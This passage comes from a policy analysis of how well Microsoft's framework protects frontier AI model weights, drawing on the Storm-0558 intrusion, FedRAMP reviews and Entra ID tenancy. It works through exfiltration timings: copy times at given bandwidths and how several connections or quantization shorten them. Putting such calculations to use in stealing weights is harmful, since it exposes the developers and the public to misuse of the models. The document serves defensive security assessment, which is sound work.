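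Microsoft acknowledged the long dispute but told ProPublica it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had fixed problems where possible. It said FedRAMP never sent it the critical findings. John Bergin, its main contact with the programme, blamed the dispute on the lack of any standard for the diagrams and conceded that "there was always something missing". He has a point, because a reviewer who cannot define a sufficient answer can keep rejecting answers. But the missing standard does not explain why the second team, which did not insist on the diagrams, also complained that it could not get what it needed.

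The reviewers could not tell whether Microsoft had left data unencrypted, and Microsoft still received the authorisation. A reader who sees "FedRAMP authorised" next to a service would assume that somebody had confirmed the encryption. The review did not cover model weights, but the Framework's statement that they are encrypted raises the same question of where the data is encrypted.

GCC High also shows that a document submitted for review can omit an important fact about access. Microsoft's written security plan for the service did not mention that foreign engineers helped maintain it. Microsoft said it had told Justice Department officials about this before 2020, but a department employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the engineers in China from ProPublica's reporting.

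Federal contractors who lie about security face heavier consequences than FedRAMP can impose. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against companies that knowingly misrepresent their security practices to the government. In December 2025 it also announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over statements about a cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty. ProPublica found no public sign of a case against Microsoft. The Framework is a public policy document, not a bid for a contract, so the False Claims Act would matter mainly if Microsoft repeated the same claims to win federal work.

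FedRAMP has since become a weaker check. It has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies the information they need to make their own decisions, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Many agencies lack the staff to assess that themselves.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

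The Board's investigation of Storm-0558 went much deeper than any of these reviews, but the US government has since removed Board members who could have followed it up. In a memo of 20 January 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the current memberships of the department's advisory committees. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that this removed the Board's non-government members, while SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that all members had gone. At the time, the Board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into telecommunications networks.

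Huffman gave the misuse of resources as his reason. An unnamed senior official told TechTarget that the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine its mission or the president's agenda. The department invited the dismissed members to reapply. Neither explanation concerned Microsoft, but the dismissals still benefited the company, because the Board's questions had forced it to correct the crash dump story.

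CISA does not appear to have published the yearly review of cloud providers' safeguards that the Board recommended. Even a review based on the providers' own answers would have let customers compare Microsoft with Amazon and Google on the same list of controls. The Secure Future Initiative reports cannot replace such a review, because Microsoft chooses what to measure in them.

### Checks inside Microsoft

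Apart from any report to the AI Office, Microsoft does the regular checking of the Framework's claims itself. Before a model that scores high or critical goes into use, staff send its assessment results to the executives in charge of AI governance and recommend whether to deploy it. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executives make the final decision and judge whether staff prepared the case in good faith. They can delegate both tasks, and Microsoft does not specify how senior or independent a delegate must be.

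One way for a signatory to the European Code to show that it has divided responsibility properly is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Microsoft may well meet this condition, since the Framework gives the decision to executives responsible for governance. But if one of them delegated a decision to somebody in the division that built the model, the roles would no longer be separate in practice.

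Microsoft promises not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about the Framework. According to its OECD filing, if a concern warrants a response, specialists assemble a team, look for the root cause and usually review the case afterwards. California has stricter requirements for the developers it covers. When a covered employee reports a danger or a violation, the developer must send that employee monthly updates on the investigation, and its directors must see the reports and responses every quarter. Both rules would make it harder for managers to thank someone for a warning and then ignore it, as happened with the escorts.

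Internal audit is the check best suited to claims about access. Internal auditors can examine systems that Microsoft would never open to outsiders, and an audit team that reports to the directors has some protection from the managers whose work it examines. Within a few weeks, the team could count the people who can open the model weights and check the current jobs of a sample of them. In the Framework, Microsoft describes its internal audit as independent but does not say how often the auditors look at model weights or whether they ever have.

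## Whether findings about email security carry over to AI model weights

The most thorough outside investigation of Microsoft's security, by the Cyber Safety Review Board, concerned a key that opened mailboxes. The Board did not examine AI models or the machines that store them. Anyone who uses its 2024 verdict to judge the Framework assumes that a company that guarded one valuable secret badly probably guards another badly too. How reasonable that assumption is depends on how similarly Microsoft protects the two.

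The missing check in the mail software was a specific fault that Microsoft fixed, so it is hardly evidence about a training cluster. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys after an outage is more relevant, because people who train models face similar choices. Memory encryption, traffic limits and second approvals can all slow down a run that occupies 16,000 chips for 38 days. If Microsoft still puts smooth operation ahead of security, the weights are at risk however modern the cluster is.

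### Reasons to carry the finding over

Microsoft itself ties the security of its models to the rest of its business. The Framework describes an "integrated full-stack approach", with safeguards in the infrastructure, the model and the system built around it. Microsoft bases this approach on the fact that it runs the infrastructure. Readers who count Azure's strengths in the company's favour for this reason should also count its weaknesses.

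The security council described in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* covers gaming as well as AI, so the same leaders oversee both. But this is fairly weak evidence that both have the same controls, because a council can reasonably approve much stricter rules for a frontier model than for a games service.

A better argument is that attackers rarely go straight for the best-guarded file. In its July 2026 progress report, Microsoft wrote that the most consequential failures usually come from identity gaps, unmanaged assets and inconsistent settings that an attacker can combine, rather than from one missing control. By then, Microsoft had shut down 1.4 million unused applications and withdrawn public access from more than 732,000 resources. These changes closed many possible routes for attackers, but they also suggest how many there had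 been. A well-protected store of weights could still be exposed through a neglected system with permission to access it.

Finally, a thief steals a signing key or a set of weights by copying it. The original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner doesn't see anything missing or broken. Microsoft did not notice the theft of its key until a customer reported strange activity in its mail. A company that relies on similar monitoring for its weights could also miss their theft.

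### What is known about the login systems behind AI clusters

The case for applying the email finding to model weights would be much stronger if the same login system controlled access to Microsoft's mailboxes and its training clusters. In the Framework and its online summaries of SFI, Microsoft does not say whether one system covers both. The available evidence comes mainly from Microsoft's advice to customers and from OpenAI's use of Azure.

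Entra ID, Microsoft's enterprise login system, controls access to AI workloads in Azure on two levels, according to Microsoft's *Understand identity architecture for AI workloads*, a course for security engineers. These are the management plane, which covers actions such as creating a server or changing who has permission to use it, and the data plane, which covers using what a resource contains, such as reading a stored file. Before anyone can manage a resource, Azure checks that the person has an account in the Entra tenant linked to it, according to Microsoft's *Azure resource management fundamentals*. If Microsoft's training machines are ordinary Azure resources, the people who manage them must log in through Entra.

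Researchers who use the machines may log in another way. Microsoft's technical community site explains how to base user accounts on Entra in high-performance clusters, but notes that these clusters commonly use other directories or local accounts on each machine. One cluster could use both, with Entra controlling the servers and a separate directory controlling who works on them.

The closest public parallel is OpenAI's research infrastructure on Azure, which OpenAI described in 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI used Entra for authentication and to spot unusual behaviour. OpenAI added its own system for granting researchers temporary access, required several people to approve infrastructure changes, and built special controls for unreleased weights. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure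 Blob Storage* describes how OpenAI also relies on Azure's general storage service for training. So at least one leading developer has built frontier models on the same services that other Azure customers use, with extra security controls. Microsoft may have organised its own clusters differently.

A company that uses Entra for both purposes can still keep accounts in separate directories, called tenants. Microsoft recommends that administrators of isolated environments use separate accounts, which allow stricter rules such as access only from secure workstations. If Microsoft follows this advice for its AI clusters, an intruder who takes over an ordinary corporate account should not be able to use it to reach the weights.

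Separate tenants are less useful when the login software has a flaw. A flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025 could have let an attacker pose as a user in almost any tenant. Separation also doesn't help much if somebody leaves a link between two tenants, like the one Midnight Blizzard used to reach corporate email.

This evidence makes it likely that Entra plays some part in protecting Microsoft's weights. It does not show whether the clusters share a tenant, administrators or devices with the rest of the company, and those links matter most when an attacker takes over an employee's account.

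### Reasons for caution

The Board investigated Microsoft as it was in 2023, and much of its criticism concerned a consumer login system more than 20 years old. The clusters that train Microsoft's current models are much newer. This is only a partial defence, because the link that exposed 38 terabytes of AI researchers' files used an ordinary feature of a modern cloud service.

The number of people with access to a model's weights is probably smaller than the number who help run Exchange Online, but larger than the number who should have been able to reach a signing key like the stolen one. SFI aimed to leave no one with access to signing keys, which is possible because software can create, use and replace a key without any employee seeing it. Researchers who train, test and adapt a model, however, need to work with its weights, or at least with programs that can read them.

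SFI is a stronger reason to discount the Board's verdict, but some of its best results, such as storing Microsoft's signing keys in hardware, do little to protect model weights. Better logins, locked-down devices and fewer excessive permissions would help more. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that its programme to reduce highly privileged access was 78% complete. It also tracked more than 98% of its production infrastructure centrally and had a policy of keeping the security logs it collected there for two years.

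It is unclear whether "production" includes the machines that train models. In its guidance on Entra, Microsoft defines a production environment as the live one that end users directly interact with. That definition covers a cluster that serves a finished model to customers, but not one that only trains models. If SFI uses the word in the same sense, the 98% figure could leave out the clusters where the weights are first created. Microsoft may well apply equally strict rules to those clusters, but the figure would not be evidence that it does.

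The Board's comparison of Microsoft with other companies is weak evidence of how well Microsoft protects model weights relative to them. The Board found that Amazon, Google and Oracle had safeguards for their login systems that Microsoft lacked, but it did not compare how any of these companies protect AI models. Microsoft could have lagged behind Google in protecting signing keys and still protect weights as well as Google does, or better.

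The biggest gap between the Storm-0558 case and the Framework concerns malicious insiders. The case provides good evidence about impostors but little about real insiders, because Microsoft found no sign that one was involved. The digital escorts are better evidence about insiders because they supervised people whom Microsoft had deliberately given a role in privileged work.

### How a key differs from a file of weights

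A hardware module protects a signing key even while the key is in use, but model weights are too large to fit in one. Weights are also exposed to attack because models have to be available online to be useful, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*).

Hardware modules can still help indirectly. Microsoft now has one called Azure Integrated HSM, which protects cryptographic keys for cloud and AI workloads. It could hold the key that decrypts a file of weights, so that a thief who copied only the encrypted file could not use it. It would not protect the weights while the model is running.

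The nearest equivalent of a hardware module for weights would be a data centre that takes in questions and sends out answers without releasing the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for one, meant to withstand the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. It protects trained models already in use. Working this way would be harder during training, when researchers keep changing the model.

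A company can revoke a stolen key within a day, which puts it in a much better position than a company whose model weights are stolen. Revocation also helped Microsoft trace the intruders. The Board explains that once Microsoft's own systems had stopped using the 2016 key, any attempt to sign something with it had to come from the attackers. Stolen weights leave no such trail, because the thief can run them on private machines.

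While a theft is under way, the position is reversed. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so it can leave in a fraction of a second over almost any connection. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, and the time it takes to copy depends on the speed of the connection:

At 100 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

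The slower connection gives the company three months to notice the theft instead of less than a day. An incomplete copy is usually of little use, so the company can still prevent most of the harm if it acts before the transfer ends. But the limit helps only if the company detects the theft in time. Microsoft took about seven weeks to detect Midnight Blizzard. In that time, a thief could have copied the terabyte about 50 times at 100 megabits per second, or just over half of it at 1 megabit per second.

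A bandwidth limit has to cover all outgoing connections together, because a thief who could use ten connections, each limited to 1 megabit per second, would need only nine days instead of 93. The thief could also shrink the file first. If the weights take up two bytes each, rounding them to half a byte would cut the 93 days to 23, at some cost to the model's quality. A limit on network traffic would not stop an insider who carries the weights out on a disk.

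Strict limits also hinder legitimate work. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens of text a second, which could be enough for a research cluster but not for a service with thousands of simultaneous users. Microsoft also has to send complete models to any outside company that runs them on its own machines. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, which an insider might also try to use.

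These differences do not all favour Microsoft. Theft of weights is easier to detect while it is happening, but weights are harder to secure and cannot be revoked once stolen. The Board's criticism of slow detection is therefore more serious for weights, because Microsoft would have to notice the theft before the copy was complete.

### The Board's practices beside the Framework's wording

The Board designed its recommendations for signing keys and login systems, but several would make sense for any secret of comparable value. The table lists the most relevant ones beside the closest wording in the Framework.

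| Practice the Board recommended | Closest wording in the Framework | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Store keys in isolated systems, using dedicated hardware where feasible | "Strong perimeter and access controls"; "Model weights are encrypted" | High tier |
| Log all access to keys and the systems that hold them | "Enhanced logging" on developers' workstations | Critical tier only, as a likely requirement |
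| Analyse those logs continuously for insiders and outsiders | Nothing on analysing logs; protection against "insider threats" in general | High tier |
| Keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards | None | – |
| Limit how much a single key can open | Limits on access to weights outside core research, safety and security teams | High tier |

Logging is the clearest gap. The Framework provides for abuse monitoring as a safety measure, but that monitoring is aimed at how people use a model rather than at the employees who can copy it.

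The match on limited scope is weaker than it looks. The Board wanted to limit the damage from one stolen key, for example by giving each customer a separate one. Microsoft promises to limit how many people can reach the weights, but anyone who copies the complete file still gets the whole model, because weights have no close equivalent of a separate key for each customer.

Frequent replacement, another of the Board's practices, does not work for weights. A company can train a better model every few months, but whoever stole the old one can still use all its abilities.

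Microsoft promises red teaming in which testers try to steal the weights of high-scoring models, a step beyond the safeguards the Board listed for login systems. Its response to the 2023 intrusion suggests a good standard for these tests. Microsoft told the Board that, for each of its 46 theories about how the key was stolen, it assigned teams to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that the company would detect it today. Before any theft of weights occurs, Microsoft could try to prove that each plausible method would fail and that it would detect an attempt.

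### How much the verdict should change an estimate

A calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the degree of sharing matters so much. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of Microsoft's actual security.

Suppose a reader who has not heard of the Board's report thinks there is a one in three chance that Microsoft protects its weights poorly. Suppose too that the same systems and habits protect both keys and weights. A verdict as harsh as the Board's might then have an 80% probability if protection of the weights is poor and a 20% probability if it is good. After reading the report, the reader should put the chance of poor protection at

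(1/3 × 0.8) ÷ (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) ≈ 67%

Suppose instead that the protection of keys and the protection of weights have nothing in common. The verdict is then equally likely whether the weights are well or poorly protected, say 40% in both cases, and the reader should stay at 33%. For the cases in between, let *s* be the probability that the same systems and habits still protect both. The verdict then has probability 0.8*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) if the weights are poorly protected, and 0.2*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) if they are well protected.

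| Probability that keys and weights share their protection (*s*) | Chance of poor protection after the verdict |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 0% | 33% |

Evidence that Microsoft's clusters rely on Entra and on the same administrators as its other systems would raise *s*. A separate tenant, newer machines and the repairs made under SFI would lower it.

The verdict is weaker evidence about whether Microsoft can stop a malicious insider, because Storm-0558 broke in from outside. If the verdict were only 1.5 times as likely with poor insider controls as with good ones, instead of four times, even complete sharing would raise the chance only from 33% to 43%.
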